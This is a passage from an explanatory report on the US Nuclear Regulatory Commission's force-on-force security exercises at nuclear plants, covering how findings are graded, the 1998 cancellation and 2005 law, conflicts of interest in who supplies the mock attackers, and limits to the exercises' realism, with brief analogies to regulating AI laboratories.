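The NRC also records a *finding* against the company and grades it by colour. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high. Once a company has corrected a Green problem, the NRC takes no further action. The other grades lead to a stronger response, which can range from extra inspections to an order to shut the plant down, depending on how many findings the plant has and how serious they are. At the two fuel facilities, the NRC instead assigns violations to one of four severity levels.

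Since 2012, the NRC's website has shown Green security findings in green and all more serious ones in blue, according to the NRC's report to Congress for 2014. The public therefore cannot distinguish between the levels of seriousness above Green. The NRC withholds the details of all these findings.

From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, and all of them led to Green findings, meaning very low significance, according to the NRC's report for 2025. That rating seems odd at first, because the attackers in an ineffective exercise normally took a complete target set.

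The likely explanation is that a Green finding was the standard result of an ineffective exercise, however badly the guards had lost. The NRC staff's 2026 paper describes it that way, not as one of several possible grades. Under the NRC's *Force-on-Force Significance Determination Process* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, every ineffective exercise receives a Green finding, whether the attackers won easily or by seconds. The earlier draft of that document, which the staff wrote to carry out the commissioners' 2018 instructions, contained the same rule.

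Neither document shows how the NRC graded failures before 2026, because the draft was not in force and the NRC kept the previous version, from 2014, confidential. The old rules may already have made Green automatic, or officials may have considered each of the eight cases and graded them all Green. Either way, the grades are poor evidence that the failures were minor.

A low severity grade is defensible. The company has to cover the weakness before the inspectors leave, so the danger doesn't last, and the staff point out that pauses and simulations can distort a result. Shutting down a plant over one mock battle would be harsh. But giving every loss the same grade hides the difference between a plant that lost because one guard made a mistake and a plant whose whole strategy was unsound.

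Under the 2026 rules, the NRC could even treat a plant that wins an exercise more severely than one that loses. If a plant wins but reveals a fault, the NRC grades that fault under its general rules for security findings, which allow grades above Green. Force-on-force inspections do turn up such faults. They produced five findings at power plants in 2025, when only two exercises were ineffective, although all five findings were of low significance.

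Companies were probably more afraid of a repeat exercise. Under the January 2026 rules, a plant that failed had to undergo another NRC-run exercise and a review of its repairs. The earlier draft would have given inspectors more choice. They could have done only a review if individual guards had made mistakes, or watched the plant's own exercise if only part of the strategy was in doubt. They would have considered a new NRC exercise if the failure called the overall strategy into question. The final rules kept a similar choice for indeterminate results, but required a new NRC exercise if the first had produced no usable information.

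In April 2026, when these rules were only three months old, the commissioners approved the staff's plan to drop the outcome labels and the automatic finding, a decision that Safford recorded.

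## Why was the programme cancelled in 1998 and made law in 2005?

The NRC ended its mock attacks on nuclear plants in September 1998 as part of an internal reorganisation. Its managers could do this because no statute required the exercises. The NRC restored them six weeks later, but by 2001 it was moving towards letting plants test themselves. Congress made the exercises compulsory in 2005.

### Before September 11

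Concern about armed attacks on plants goes back at least to 1977, when GAO concluded that plants could not repel well-armed intruders who knew the site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Drops Anti-Terrorist Tests at Nuclear Plants* (1998). The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) dates the first force-on-force exercises to 1982. NRC fact sheets date the programme from 1991, when the Operational Safeguards Response Evaluation (OSRE) began.

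OSRE replaced an earlier series of security reviews. In a February 1991 paper, NRC staff told the commissioners that most of the serious weaknesses found in those reviews were in capabilities the regulations already required. The main cause was that nobody had measured the plants' security systems against the design basis threat. The NRC's *Ad-Hoc Review Panel Report on the Differing Professional View* (1998) quotes the 1991 paper because the problem was still unsolved seven years later.

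An OSRE team had one or two inspectors from the NRC's regional offices, three people from headquarters and three contractors. Each inspection involved two visits to the plant, as later inspections did, and each test covered four target sets. The programme was so small that the NRC inspected each plant only about once every eight years, and plants got six to ten months' notice, according to the transcript of a public meeting of the NRC's commissioners, *Briefing on Safeguards Performance Assessment* (1999).

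The NRC chose the targets and the industry supplied the attackers, who were guards from the plant itself, guards from other plants or police officers. Edwin Lyman of UCS writes in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that the NRC provided the mock adversary force, but he seems to be mistaken. Richard Rosano, the head of the NRC's reactor safeguards section, told the commissioners at the 1999 meeting that "we do not attack the plants", and the Inspector General's account matches Rosano's.

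The attacking force was probably small. *The NRC's Dirty Little Secret* (Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman, 2003) says the NRC had never required plants to withstand more than three attackers, fighting as one team with hand-held automatic rifles and helped by at most one insider. The NRC doesn't publish the number of attackers, and Hirsch, Lochbaum and Lyman were long-standing critics of the agency. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led OSRE, told the commissioners that his exercises had never used the full design basis threat.

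### Twenty-seven defeats

By 1998, according to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 of those tested (47 per cent) had failed to stop the attackers. NRC documents support these figures. *Status of NRC OSRE Program* (1998) reports that 11 plants had not yet been evaluated, which is consistent with 57 tested out of 68. In 1999, Orrik gave the commissioners the same failure rate and said that the attackers had destroyed a target set about 40 times at 27 plants. However, the figures for defeats all seem to come from Orrik, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

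The dispute inside the NRC was about what a defeat meant. Under OSRE's guidelines, the guards lost if the attackers realistically reached a critical target set and simulated destroying it. When the planners drew up the target sets, they had considered what operators could do, but nobody worked out after a loss whether the operators could still have saved the reactor. Orrik said this question had been outside his remit. He thought some of the losses would inevitably have led to a release above the NRC's dose limits, but others very likely would not have, because the operators could have stepped in.

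Rosano read the same inspection reports, with help from some regional inspectors, and found significant weaknesses in only 6 or 7 per cent of cases. If he was counting plants, that is about four out of 57. He called the 47 per cent figure misleading because it left out the operators' actions and the plants' backup safety systems. But the NRC had not yet analysed how much difference these made. When Commissioner Edward McGaffigan asked whether anyone had gone back to check the old cases, Rosano said a task force planned to do so.

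Orrik's number is the better measure of how the guards performed, since the mock attackers beat them at nearly half of the plants. Neither that number nor Rosano's measures how many of those attacks would have melted a reactor core.

Even as a measure of the guards, the figure is biased in both directions. The Los Angeles Times reported a claim by Orrik that plants used an average of 80 per cent more security staff in the exercises than their security plans called for. With fewer guards and no warning, they might have lost more often. But some of the attackers were the plant's own guards, who knew its layout and defences better than most terrorists would.

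### A test without a penalty

Losing an OSRE brought no penalty because of how the NRC interpreted its rules. Each company wrote a security plan to meet a list of specific requirements, and the NRC approved it. From the early 1980s the agency assumed that a plant with an approved plan could also defeat the design basis threat, so a company that followed its plan was complying with the rules. OSRE tested that assumption. If a plan called for five armed responders and the exercise showed that the plant needed eight, the plant would be vulnerable, but its owner would have broken no rule that the NRC was willing to enforce.

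Companies therefore made their repairs voluntarily. Rosano assured the commissioners that the companies had fixed every weakness. One of the inspectors who opposed the cancellation told the NRC review panel that some companies had later withdrawn the extra measures they had needed to pass.

The industry complained that the exercises were becoming more demanding although the regulations hadn't changed. Preparing for one could cost a plant between $140,000 and $800,000. John McGaha, an executive at Entergy, which ran several plants, complained to the commissioners of "creep". Each plant copied what had helped earlier ones pass, so the standard kept rising without anyone having decided to raise it. Ralph Beedle of NEI showed photographs of a gun turret and of a gate with a keypad lock, whose combination was posted beside it. The plant had installed the gate to delay attackers by ten seconds,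 and Beedle thought it ridiculous for a plant's safety to depend on so short a delay. Ten seconds can matter when the guards are only just in time, but the plant's own staff also had to enter the code whenever they went through.

Orrik denied any creep, saying he had used the same criteria throughout. Samuel Collins, a senior NRC manager, disagreed, saying that companies hired consultants and staged rehearsals partly because a failure would damage public confidence. Both accounts can be true, because plants can compete to pass a test that never changes. When the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, suggested that Beedle tell plants to stop adding defences before an exercise, Beedle said they would reply that his license wasn't at risk.

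A regulator of AI laboratories could face the same problem. If it approved a laboratory's written security framework and then judged the laboratory by an attack that the framework did not cover, the laboratory could fairly ask whether it was required to follow the framework or to stop the attack.

### The cancellation

NRC managers decided in the summer of 1998 to eliminate OSRE. Rosano gave the Los Angeles Times their reasons: the agency was reorganising, partly because its budget was falling, and there was a debate about whether it had the legal authority to run the programme. He added that some companies resented the high cost of exercises they thought the NRC had no power to demand.

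Orrik objected on 7 August through the NRC's formal procedure for staff dissent, the Differing Professional View. He argued that the agency had no other programme for inspecting plants' defences against terrorists. Security managers had told him that they could not justify the cost of training whole shifts of guards without the prospect of another visit. A one-page letter supporting him followed on 13 August, according to an NRC (1999) index of the correspondence. On 21 August three security specialists in the agency's Region IV, Thomas Dexter, Bruce Earnest and Dennis Schaefer, filed their own dissent. The Los Angeles Times reported that 11 officials had objected in writing, and quoted a memorandum in which three Dallas-based specialists said the NRC had "placed industry profits ahead of public health and safety".

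The exercises stopped on 30 September. About three weeks earlier, the NRC had advised plants to increase their security.

An internal panel reviewed the dissents and accepted their main factual claim, that most plants complied with their security plans but could not necessarily show that they could defeat the design basis threat. It still recommended ending OSREs until the NRC had resolved the mismatch, because a rule restricts *backfits*, which are new requirements that the NRC imposes on plants it has already licensed. The agency normally has to justify a backfit with a formal analysis. If plants were adding guards to pass OSREs, the exercises might be imposing new requirements without that analysis.

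The panel's reasoning was sound, but it was optimistic about how quickly the NRC could change the rules. NRC staff had agreed in September 1996 to consider changing them, and the mismatch remained two years later. Plants could have gone untested for years while the agency worked on it.

Management's other reasons look weaker. The programme had three staff and cost about $90,000 a year, so cutting it could save the NRC very little, even if that figure left out salaries. The companies bore most of the expense. On legal authority, the NRC's general counsel, Karen Cyr, told the commissioners in 1999 that the agency had always been able to act against a plant that failed the general requirement to stop the design basis threat. The NRC had chosen to enforce the plans instead, which largely created the doubt about its authority.

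The Los Angeles Times published its story on 3 November. The next day the NRC (1998) called such reports misleading, saying that other security inspections continued and that OSRE and its predecessor had between them tested every plant. This was a poor answer to the dissenters, because the inspections that continued were mostly for compliance.

On 10 November Jackson ordered the staff to reinstate OSRE immediately, starting with the 11 untested plants. She also ordered a review of the security regulations and told the staff to speed up a study of how much performance testing plants needed. Lyman believes that the publicity forced the NRC to act, and the timing supports him. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield told Orrik in public that his dissent deserved credit too, though Merrifield disagreed with parts of it.

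### The plan for plants to test themselves

The OSRE programme resumed in 1999 with new rules. Plants could use only as many guards as their security plans promised, and backup guards had to start from wherever they were when the attack began, including the cafeteria. Both changes made the exercises harder to pass. Control-room operators now also took part, which could make the exercises easier to pass because the NRC would consider afterwards whether the operators' actions could have prevented a release of radiation. Watts Bar in Tennessee was the first plant tested under the new rules, and it borrowed its mock attackers from another plant.

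Meanwhile, NRC staff designed a permanent replacement. A new regulation would require every plant to hold a small drill each quarter and a large exercise every two years, and to fix the weaknesses they revealed. The plants would run the exercises themselves. Regional inspectors would normally attend the large ones, and a fuller NRC team would attend only some. The staff expected that sending smaller teams would let them double the number of visits without hiring anyone.

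The plan had advantages over a test every eight years that nobody could enforce. Orrik at first thought it too weak, and filed a second dissent on 3 February 1999. By the May meeting he had seen more of the details and called the proposals "reasonable and responsible", provided that the NRC carried them out. Lyman doesn't mention this change of mind. Orrik supported the plan because it kept inspectors coming back at set intervals, and he told the commissioners that the industry was not ready to test itself without them.

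The industry proposed reducing the NRC's role further through "self-assessment", in which plants would run their own force-on-force exercises and the NRC would only observe. The NRC would lose the power it had under OSRE to choose the targets and scenarios. Lyman argues that this gave companies too many chances to skew the exercises in their own guards' favour.

Even a plant that liked OSRE and often tested itself found the NRC's exercises different from its own. Jack Wallace, the security manager at the San Onofre plant in California, told the Los Angeles Times that his own drills were like a practice session and OSRE was "the big game". He said the NRC's team brought "a new set of eyes" and might run five or six scenarios where his staff would run one or two.

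According to Lyman, the NRC was on track to adopt the industry's proposal when the September 11 attacks happened. He had opposed the proposal, but the 1999 meeting makes his claim believable. The NRC's staff already wanted plants to run the exercises, so the remaining disagreement was mostly about how closely the agency would watch. Collins said the programme should not depend on the NRC for its success, and that inspectors might eventually skip some exercises. Jackson warned him against a system in which the agency looked at a plant once and stayed away for 20 years.

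Several commissioners also doubted that nuclear plants needed so much protection. Greta Dicus said she was troubled that they were so much more heavily fortified than chemical plants. European regulators had told McGaffigan that a typical plant in their countries might have one guard at the gate. Merrifield wondered whether the NRC was going too far. None of them proposed abandoning testing, but they had little reason to resist a cheaper version.

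### Rebuilding the exercises

After September 11, any proposal to relax plant security became politically difficult, and the self-assessment plan lapsed. The NRC also suspended its mock attack exercises while it reviewed its whole security programme. In February 2002 it ordered plants to add patrols, guards and barriers within six months, but it had no exercises to test these emergency measures. Hirsch and colleagues complained in spring 2003 that nobody could judge how much protection the measures had added, since the exercises were only just resuming.

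The NRC rebuilt the programme in three stages, according to its Office of the Inspector General. It first held tabletop drills at seven plants to test the new defences against attackers of different strengths. It then ran more complex pilot exercises at 14 plants. Hirsch and colleagues suspected that the plants that volunteered were those that expected to pass. That would be a serious flaw in a survey of the industry's security, but it mattered less here because the pilots were also meant to show the NRC how to run more realistic exercises. Finally, the agency held transitional exercises at a sample of plants, using attackers with the greater capabilities set out in the revised design basis threat.

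The pilot tests showed that the mock attackers did not always fight as well as a credible, trained enemy would. In December 2003 the commissioners decided that the industry should supply a trained pool of attackers. The NRC received many letters about the choice of contractor in autumn 2004.

The full programme restarted in November 2004. The NRC would visit each plant at least once every three years instead of about once every eight.

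### Section 170D

The three-year cycle was still only the NRC's own policy, which a later set of managers could have reversed. Congress removed that option in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which codified the programme, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* puts it. Lyman credits Edward Markey, then a member of the House of Representatives, who had also written to the NRC about Orrik's concerns. The provision became Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, the main US law on civilian nuclear power. It places these duties on the NRC:

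- It must evaluate security at each plant at least once every three years, and the evaluation must include force-on-force exercises.
- The exercises must simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable.
- The NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the result of an exercise.
- It must make sure that companies correct serious defects in their guards' performance.
- It must report the results to Congress every year.

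The first duty rules out another cancellation like the one in 1998, and the fourth addresses the earlier problem that nobody had to act after a defeat. The annual reports give the public a count of failures, which in 1998 had reached the newspapers through a dissenter's memo.

The second and third duties leave more to the NRC's judgement. The NRC can use the word "practicable" to justify simulated weapons, but also shortcuts that merely save money. A duty to mitigate conflicts of interest is weaker than a duty to avoid them, so the industry can supply the attackers as long as the NRC takes steps to limit the effect on the result.

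Section 170D requires the NRC to conduct the evaluation, which is why Lyman calls the 2026 decision to observe the plants' own exercises instead "legally dubious". The section doesn't specify who should play the attackers or how many exercises an evaluation needs.

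## Who should play the attackers?

The law requires the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest in its exercises. The most obvious conflict arises when the mock attackers want the guards to win. They can take a poor route, move slowly or make too much noise, letting a badly defended plant pass.

Under OSRE, the attackers were often guards from the plant they attacked. To succeed, a guard had to embarrass his employer and defeat his own coworkers. NRC (2004), replying to letters from the public, wrote that licensees' employees had played the attackers from the start, which is further evidence against Edwin Lyman's statement that the NRC supplied the attackers.

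The NRC changed the arrangement mainly because the attackers weren't good enough. According to an archived NRC fact sheet, mixing guards and police officers made the teams uneven. One plant might face a police tactical team and another its own off-duty guards, so a successful defense at the first plant was stronger evidence of good security than one at the second.

### The five options of December 2003

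In May 2003 the NRC's security office asked one of its specialists to find a better source of attackers. By August the staff had agreed on a team supplied by the industry. On 3 December they sent the commissioners a paper, SECY-03-0208, that set out five options. The paper doesn't appear in the NRC's *Combined Index of Related Commission Documents for 2003*, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General described it in its 2006 inquiry.

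The inquiry gives no dollar figures and discusses timing mainly for the options that involved federal attackers. The assessments of independence in the table below are inferences from who would employ the attackers.

| Option | Cost and time | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Each plant finds attackers for each exercise, as before | No new team to pay for and no delay | Very low, since the attackers may work at the plant |
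| Each company trains its own team to NRC standards | Every company pays to train a team | Low, since the attackers work for the plant's owner |
| The industry trains a shared pool to NRC standards | The industry pays, and the NRC expects the pool to be ready by autumn 2004 | Moderate, since the attackers can come from other companies |
| The NRC uses its own staff or contractors | About 40 new employees, plus equipment, training and facilities; up to a year to set up | High, if the contractors don't also work for plants |
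| Another federal agency supplies the attackers | No agency has people readily available, so this takes time | High, with the same condition |

The staff recommended the shared pool, and the chairman, Nils Diaz, and two other commissioners approved it on 23 December. The staff's main reason was that guards would spend two or three years as attackers and then return to their plants and teach their colleagues what they had learned. A single pool would also give every plant a similar opponent. An NRC team would have needed 40 recruits with experience in special operations or security, and the staff didn't believe they could hire and train them by the commissioners' deadline of October 2004.

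The argument about time was weaker than it looks. Diaz thought setting up an NRC team could take up to a year, which would have meant missing the deadline by about two months. That is a short delay for a programme meant to run indefinitely, and the NRC could have borrowed attackers from the industry in the meantime. The commissioners did tell the staff to be ready to create an NRC team if the industry's proved inadequate.

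Diaz also objected on principle. He thought that supplying the attackers was the industry's responsibility, because the industry had to protect its plants, and he was willing to use federal employees only as a last resort. But guarding a plant is a different duty from finding out whether the guards are good enough. The NRC had already accepted that difference when it kept control of the targets and the final judgement.

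### Could the attackers become too good?

The industry didn't want a shared team either. In the summer of 2003, NEI and a group of senior industry executives told the NRC they preferred to keep the existing arrangement. If it had to change, they wanted each company to train its own attackers. They worried that a single team would improve with practice until it was stronger than the design basis threat, and that plants would then fail against an enemy they weren't required to defeat.

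The worry has some basis. The design basis threat can specify the number of attackers and their weapons, but skill is much harder to specify, and the public version describes the attackers only as well trained. The NRC planned 25 inspections for its 2009 budget year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Force-on-Force Inspection Program* (2009). People who stage mock attacks that often will learn things about American reactors that a terrorist group could hardly learn from its own training.

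A team with too little skill is also a problem, and it is the one the NRC found in its pilot exercises. The NRC could stop a skilled team from going too far, because its inspectors approved the attackers' plans and could reject tactics beyond the design basis threat. Rotating people off the team after two or three years would also limit their experience, although the staff gave a different reason for the rotation.

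NEI's preferred option would have kept the attackers from being too skilled by giving up much of the benefit of a standing team. Each company's attackers would have practised less and worked for the company whose guards they were attacking.

### The Energy Department's offer

The Department of Energy had experience with force-on-force exercises at nuclear weapons sites and was already helping the NRC with equipment and training for the pilot exercises. In June 2003 it offered in writing to supply a permanent team of attackers, along with the controllers who referee the exercises. Supplying the controllers would have dealt with another weakness, since the plants were providing the referees as well as the attackers.

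SECY-03-0208 didn't mention the offer. The NRC official who developed the five options told the Inspector General that he had briefed the commissioners in person and explained that the Department of Energy would be the contractor if they chose an NRC team, and could meet their deadline. He admitted that he hadn't told them about the written offer. Diaz and the two commissioners who voted with him couldn't recall hearing of it, and Diaz said the staff should have told him.

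The head of the NRC's security office remembered that his staff had doubted whether the department had enough people for so many exercises. That might have been a good reason to reject the offer, but the commissioners could have weighed it themselves. The Inspector General concluded that the proposal was viable, could have met the deadline and belonged in the paper. The commissioners chose an industry team partly to save time, when the staff knew of a more independent team that might have been ready just as soon.

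The federal team would have been less independent than it sounds, because the department expected to hire the attackers from Wackenhut Services, Inc. That company guarded no nuclear power plants, but its parent, the Wackenhut Corporation, guarded about half of them.

### The guards' employer becomes the attackers' employer

In January 2004 the NRC told the industry it wanted a team, called the *composite adversary force*, that could start trial exercises in August and the full programme in November. In May it issued standards for the attackers' fitness, training and knowledge of offensive tactics, since guards normally learn only to defend. According to the manual, these standards were not requirements.

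NEI received two bids for the work and in June gave a three-year contract to the Wackenhut Corporation itself. An NEI official explained that Wackenhut already had the administrative systems, a supply of trained guards and experience with the exercises. The contract gave it at most eight weeks to set up and train the team.

The choice surprised the NRC. The official who developed the options had pictured NEI managing guards on loan from their plants. He was thinking of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that reviews how plants operate and borrows many of its reviewers from them for two years at a time. He told the Inspector General that he had never considered that NEI might hire a security company. His division director wondered whether Wackenhut would attack plants guarded by its competitors more aggressively than those it guarded itself.

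The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, wrote to Diaz that the arrangement was "a blatant conflict of interest". By its count, Wackenhut guarded 30 of the 64 plants, and at those plants the company's employees would be testing their own colleagues. POGO argued that nobody would trust the results, however closely the NRC watched. It supported a full-time team but wanted the government to run it.

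POGO also criticized Wackenhut's record. The company had guarded the Indian Point 2 reactor from 1986 to 2003. When a consultant for the plant's new owner questioned the guards, only 19 per cent said they could adequately defend it. Some said Wackenhut had staged drills so that the mock attackers would lose. Most of POGO's examples concern how Wackenhut managed its guards, which doesn't show that it would cheat as an attacker. The staged drills are more relevant, because they suggest that managers at at least one of its sites cared more about winning exercises than about learning from them.

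Wackenhut had a commercial reason to make the exercises too easy at plants it guarded and unusually hard at plants guarded by competitors. If its attackers beat its own guards, it would embarrass a customer and might lose the contract to guard the plant, whereas beating a competitor's guards might win it new business.

### The case for Wackenhut

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replied that Wackenhut's knowledge of nuclear plants would make its attackers harder to beat. In letters to Greenpeace and other groups, the NRC stressed that its own staff, not the attackers, designed, ran and judged the exercises. Stephen Floyd of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade group, challenged anyone to produce a better team, according to MSNBC's *Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security*. He also called a terrorist attack on a nuclear plant very unlikely, which might justify caring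 less about the tests but would not justify letting Wackenhut take part in them.

Wackenhut's officials argued that any company NEI picked would face the same suspicion, because every plant is guarded by a security company. They had a point, since few other companies had the necessary experience. A regulator looking for people to test AI laboratories could run into the same shortage. But the argument only compares security companies with each other, so it doesn't count against using a federal team.

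The best of these replies was that the NRC controlled the scenarios. That control stopped Wackenhut from choosing an easy target for its own guards, but it couldn't ensure that the attackers fought hard once the exercise began.

In August 2004 the NRC asked NEI how it would keep the two sides of Wackenhut apart. NEI made three commitments the following month:

- The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive. Until then he had reported to the head of the division that guarded the plants.
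- Wackenhut would recruit attackers from all plants, including those that its competitors guarded.
- Nobody would take part in an attack on the plant where he or she normally worked.

The last commitment ended the worst practice of the OSRE years and was easy to check against a list of names. The second was also easy to check, and by 2006 about a third of the attackers came from other security companies. The first achieved less, because both managers now reported to the same chief executive, who was responsible for the success of both businesses. An NRC official visited Wackenhut's headquarters, looked at the organisation chart and met the chief executive. But NEI's director of security conceded that nobody could verify whom the manager really answered to, and that NEI had to take the chief executive at his word.

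### The guards who knew what was coming

Critics of the contract could point to a recent case of cheating. Wackenhut employees guarded the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, a Department of Energy site that stores highly enriched uranium. In January 2004 the department's inspector general, Greg Friedman, reported that guards had seen the scenarios for a June 2003 exercise in advance. According to POGO, Friedman called the results "tainted and unreliable" and, drawing on testimony from more than 30 people, found a pattern of such behaviour going back almost two decades.

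The case was damaging for Wackenhut, but it only partly supports using government attackers, because Y-12 and the testing programme both belonged to the government. If the pattern really lasted for almost 20 years, the department had long failed to keep its tests secret, whoever the guards worked for.

Cheating of this kind also doesn't need the attackers' help, because guards who know which door to watch can beat a team that is trying its best. The Wackenhut contract made it easier to leak the plan, because the attack's planners and the guards it was meant to surprise could have the same employer. Separate employers would remove that channel, but the plant's own staff would still need to know the plan to prepare the exercise safely.

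### What the Inspector General found

Complaints from the public and members of Congress led the NRC Office of the Inspector General to examine the Wackenhut arrangement. The office reported in May 2006 that NEI and Wackenhut had taken reasonable steps to reduce the conflict, but that nobody could guarantee complete separation between Wackenhut's guards and its attackers or be certain that the two groups weren't sharing details of the exercises. NEI and Wackenhut had made their commitments voluntarily, and the NRC had no power to enforce them. If Wackenhut broke them, the NRC's main remedy was to replace Wackenhut's attackers with its own team.

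The inquiry was more critical of how the NRC handled its exercise schedule. The agency normally gave a plant ten weeks' notice of an exercise. In January 2005 it gave NEI the dates for the next six months, though NEI only passed them to Wackenhut. The NRC later cut this to three months of dates at a time. It also gave two of its contractors the schedule for the next three years, and the Inspector General saw no operational need for that either.

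At least one exercise date may have leaked. An official at a company that owned nuclear plants tried to learn the date as early as possible, and an employee on loan from that company to NEI may have supplied it. People who knew the dates also changed jobs. NEI's manager for the attackers left by December 2005, with the schedule still in his filing cabinet, and his successor later went to work for a plant owner. In March 2006, the Wackenhut executive who managed the attackers, and whose job included keeping them separate from the guards, moved to another post in the company.

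Learning the date early helps a plant less than learning the target, but it still gives the plant more time to rehearse, repair alarms and schedule its best guards. The exercise would then show how the plant performs at its best instead of on an ordinary day.

Some of the precautions were better. People who needed sensitive details signed agreements not to share them. The Wackenhut executive received the schedule before he had signed one, but he required his attackers to sign, though the NRC didn't require it. He also didn't tell them which plant they would attack until they had reached the city.

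During the exercises, NRC contractors followed the attackers around the site. The inspectors knew where each guard should start and how long each should take to reach a new position after an alarm. If a guard ran to the right door before anything had happened there, the inspectors had reason to suspect a leak. Staff from the Inspector General's office watched exercises at San Onofre in California, Vermont Yankee in Vermont and Oconee in South Carolina, and interviewed guards and attackers. They saw no irregularities and judged that the NRC's measures appeared sufficient to detect cheating or a leaked scenario.

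That judgement is more convincing for leaks than for attackers who don't try hard. Observers can detect a guard moving too early by timing him, but they would struggle to tell whether an attacker who waits behind a wall for another ten seconds is cautious, tired or deliberately helping his employer. Three exercises are also a small sample, and everyone taking part had a good reason to behave well while auditors were watching.

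The NRC could have looked for favouritism by comparing how often the attackers won at plants guarded by Wackenhut and at those guarded by its competitors, though it would have needed several years of exercises to see a clear difference. Outsiders couldn't make the comparison, because the NRC stopped publishing its security findings for individual plants in 2004.

Wackenhut also had a reason to attack well at every plant. NEI could end the contract on ten days' notice if the attackers fell below the required standard, and the executive who managed them said he attended most exercises partly for that reason. The risk of losing the contract would discourage an obviously weak attack, but probably not a slightly weak one.

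### Two teams since 2018

The industry has supplied and paid for the attackers ever since. The commissioners considered the question again in 2008 and kept the NEI team. NEI continued to handle matters such as pay, training and travel schedules, while the NRC controlled what the attackers did in an inspection. The Inspector General's 2009 audit described the separation between attackers and guards as an NRC requirement, which was firmer than the voluntary promises of 2004. But a private company that guarded plants still managed the team.

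The arrangement depended on companies remaining members of NEI. Two large plant owners, Entergy and NextEra, left NEI on 1 February 2018 and couldn't agree with it on terms for using its attackers. They proposed a joint team of their own employees. In the first version of the plan, Entergy guards would have attacked Entergy plants and NextEra guards would have attacked NextEra plants, so a team that fought well would have harmed its own employer. The plan also didn't clearly separate the attackers' managers from the guards' managers.

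The NRC approved the joint team but watched it more closely. It had to take people from other work to do this, and charged the two companies an extra $455,296 for the oversight in 2018. NRC staff reported the following year that the team had taken part in seven inspections, met or exceeded the agency's standards and shown no sign of an actual conflict of interest.

The split led the commissioners to ask for alternatives. In *Options for a Long-Term Alternative to the Nuclear Energy Institute Composite Adversary* (2019), Margaret Doane, the NRC's executive director for operations, gave them three. The industry could continue to supply one or more teams, or the NRC could either hire a company to supply a single team or use a West Virginia National Guard battalion that specialised in protecting critical infrastructure. The staff had also considered the Department of Energy and two parts of the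 Defense Department, but only the National Guard was interested.

The National Guard had no connection with the nuclear industry, so the staff foresaw no conflict of interest, while two of the three companies they consulted already worked for nuclear plants. The Guard also appeared to be the cheapest choice, although companies had refused to share much about what their teams cost. The staff expected it to take 10 to 13 months to make an agreement with the Guard and train the soldiers, and at least 14 months to hire a company.

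Doane nevertheless recommended the industry's teams, while acknowledging that they carried the greatest risk of a conflict. The staff gave extra weight to the benefit that had persuaded them in 2003, which was that guards take what they learn back to their plants. Attackers also learn how to get past the defences of many plants during their 18 to 24 months on the team, and the staff thought it safer for people with that knowledge to stay in the industry. But an attacker who expects to return to a job at a nuclear plant has a reason not to antagonise the people there.

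The industry would have paid for the attackers in every case, because under either alternative the NRC would have recovered the cost through the fees that plants pay. Cost was therefore not a good reason to prefer the industry's teams. Under the alternatives, however, the NRC would have hired the attackers. Some of the staff preferred the National Guard for these reasons.

They also pointed out that the NRC must hold exercises every three years, but no rule requires a company to provide attackers. If a company stopped providing them, the NRC would have to find replacements quickly, and it had no plan for this. In 2003 the commissioners had told their staff to be ready to replace the industry's team with an NRC team if it failed. By 2019 the threat of replacement was much weaker.

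The commissioners chose the industry's teams again in October 2019 and allowed companies to create more with the NRC's approval. In its 2026 background paper, the NRC still counted only two, the NEI team and the one that Entergy and NextEra manage. These teams are due to play the attackers until the NRC-run exercises end after 2028, when plants will supply their own attackers.

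## How realistic are the exercises?

Even attackers who try their hardest can't reproduce a real raid, because nobody dies, the guards know roughly when the attack is coming, and a referee can stop the fighting. How much these differences matter depends on which side they favour. If they mostly help the guards, a win for the guards is weak evidence that the plant is secure, but a loss is a bad sign. A win is more impressive if the differences mostly help the attackers, and a loss may then mean little. The nuclear exercises have differences of both kinds, along with other flaws that just make the results hard to interpret.

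The best independent description comes from GAO, whose staff watched three inspections at two plants soon after the programme restarted in November 2004. The exercises had become more realistic by then. Laser gear now recorded hits, which participants had previously judged for themselves. The attacking force was as large as the new design basis threat allowed, and it had a simulated vehicle bomb, explosives and information from an insider.

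### What helps the guards

Companies learned the date of an inspection 8 to 12 weeks ahead, down from six to ten months under OSRE. The notice period was still 8 to 12 weeks in 2009, when the NRC Office of the Inspector General audited the programme. Some notice is unavoidable, because the plant needs time to arrange the second shift of guards and train controllers, and because a surprise mock attack on a site whose guards carry loaded guns could get somebody killed.

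In the exercises that GAO watched, the guards might have guessed roughly when the attack would begin, because the NRC followed the same schedule for day and night attacks and the attackers typically struck soon after the agreed time window opened. Observers from other plants could learn the NRC's habits before their own inspections. NRC officials replied that the attackers sometimes waited longer to keep the guards uncertain.

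A few minutes of extra alertness can decide an exercise. In the earlier example, which described an attack as a race, whether the guards arrived in time depended on how soon somebody noticed the attackers. A camera operator who expects an attack within 15 minutes is much more likely to be watching the fence than one halfway through an ordinary night shift.

The guards also know how many attackers to expect. At one plant, once they had accounted for the number of attackers in the design basis threat, some guards left their bullet-resistant posts outside and moved indoors. Those posts covered a gap that the attackers had made in the perimeter. In a real attack, the guards couldn't have known that nobody else would come through the gap.

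Extra guards can also help the defenders. GAO read about another inspection in which a plant used more guards than its security plan required. The plant had temporarily added guards because of a national threat warning and had misunderstood the rules. The NRC said the extra guards played no part in stopping the attackers.

An exercise ends when the guards win, so if they stop the attackers near the fence, the defences inside the buildings go untested. GAO thought this wasted an expensive test. NEI agreed, and wanted the attackers to challenge each layer of the defence in turn. NRC officials said the idea was worth considering but that they would first have to work out how to do it. The commissioners had recently approved a different way to test strong plants further, which allowed a plant that clearly won the first two of its three exercises to volunteer to face an attack beyond the design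 basis threat. The later cut to two exercises presumably ended that option.

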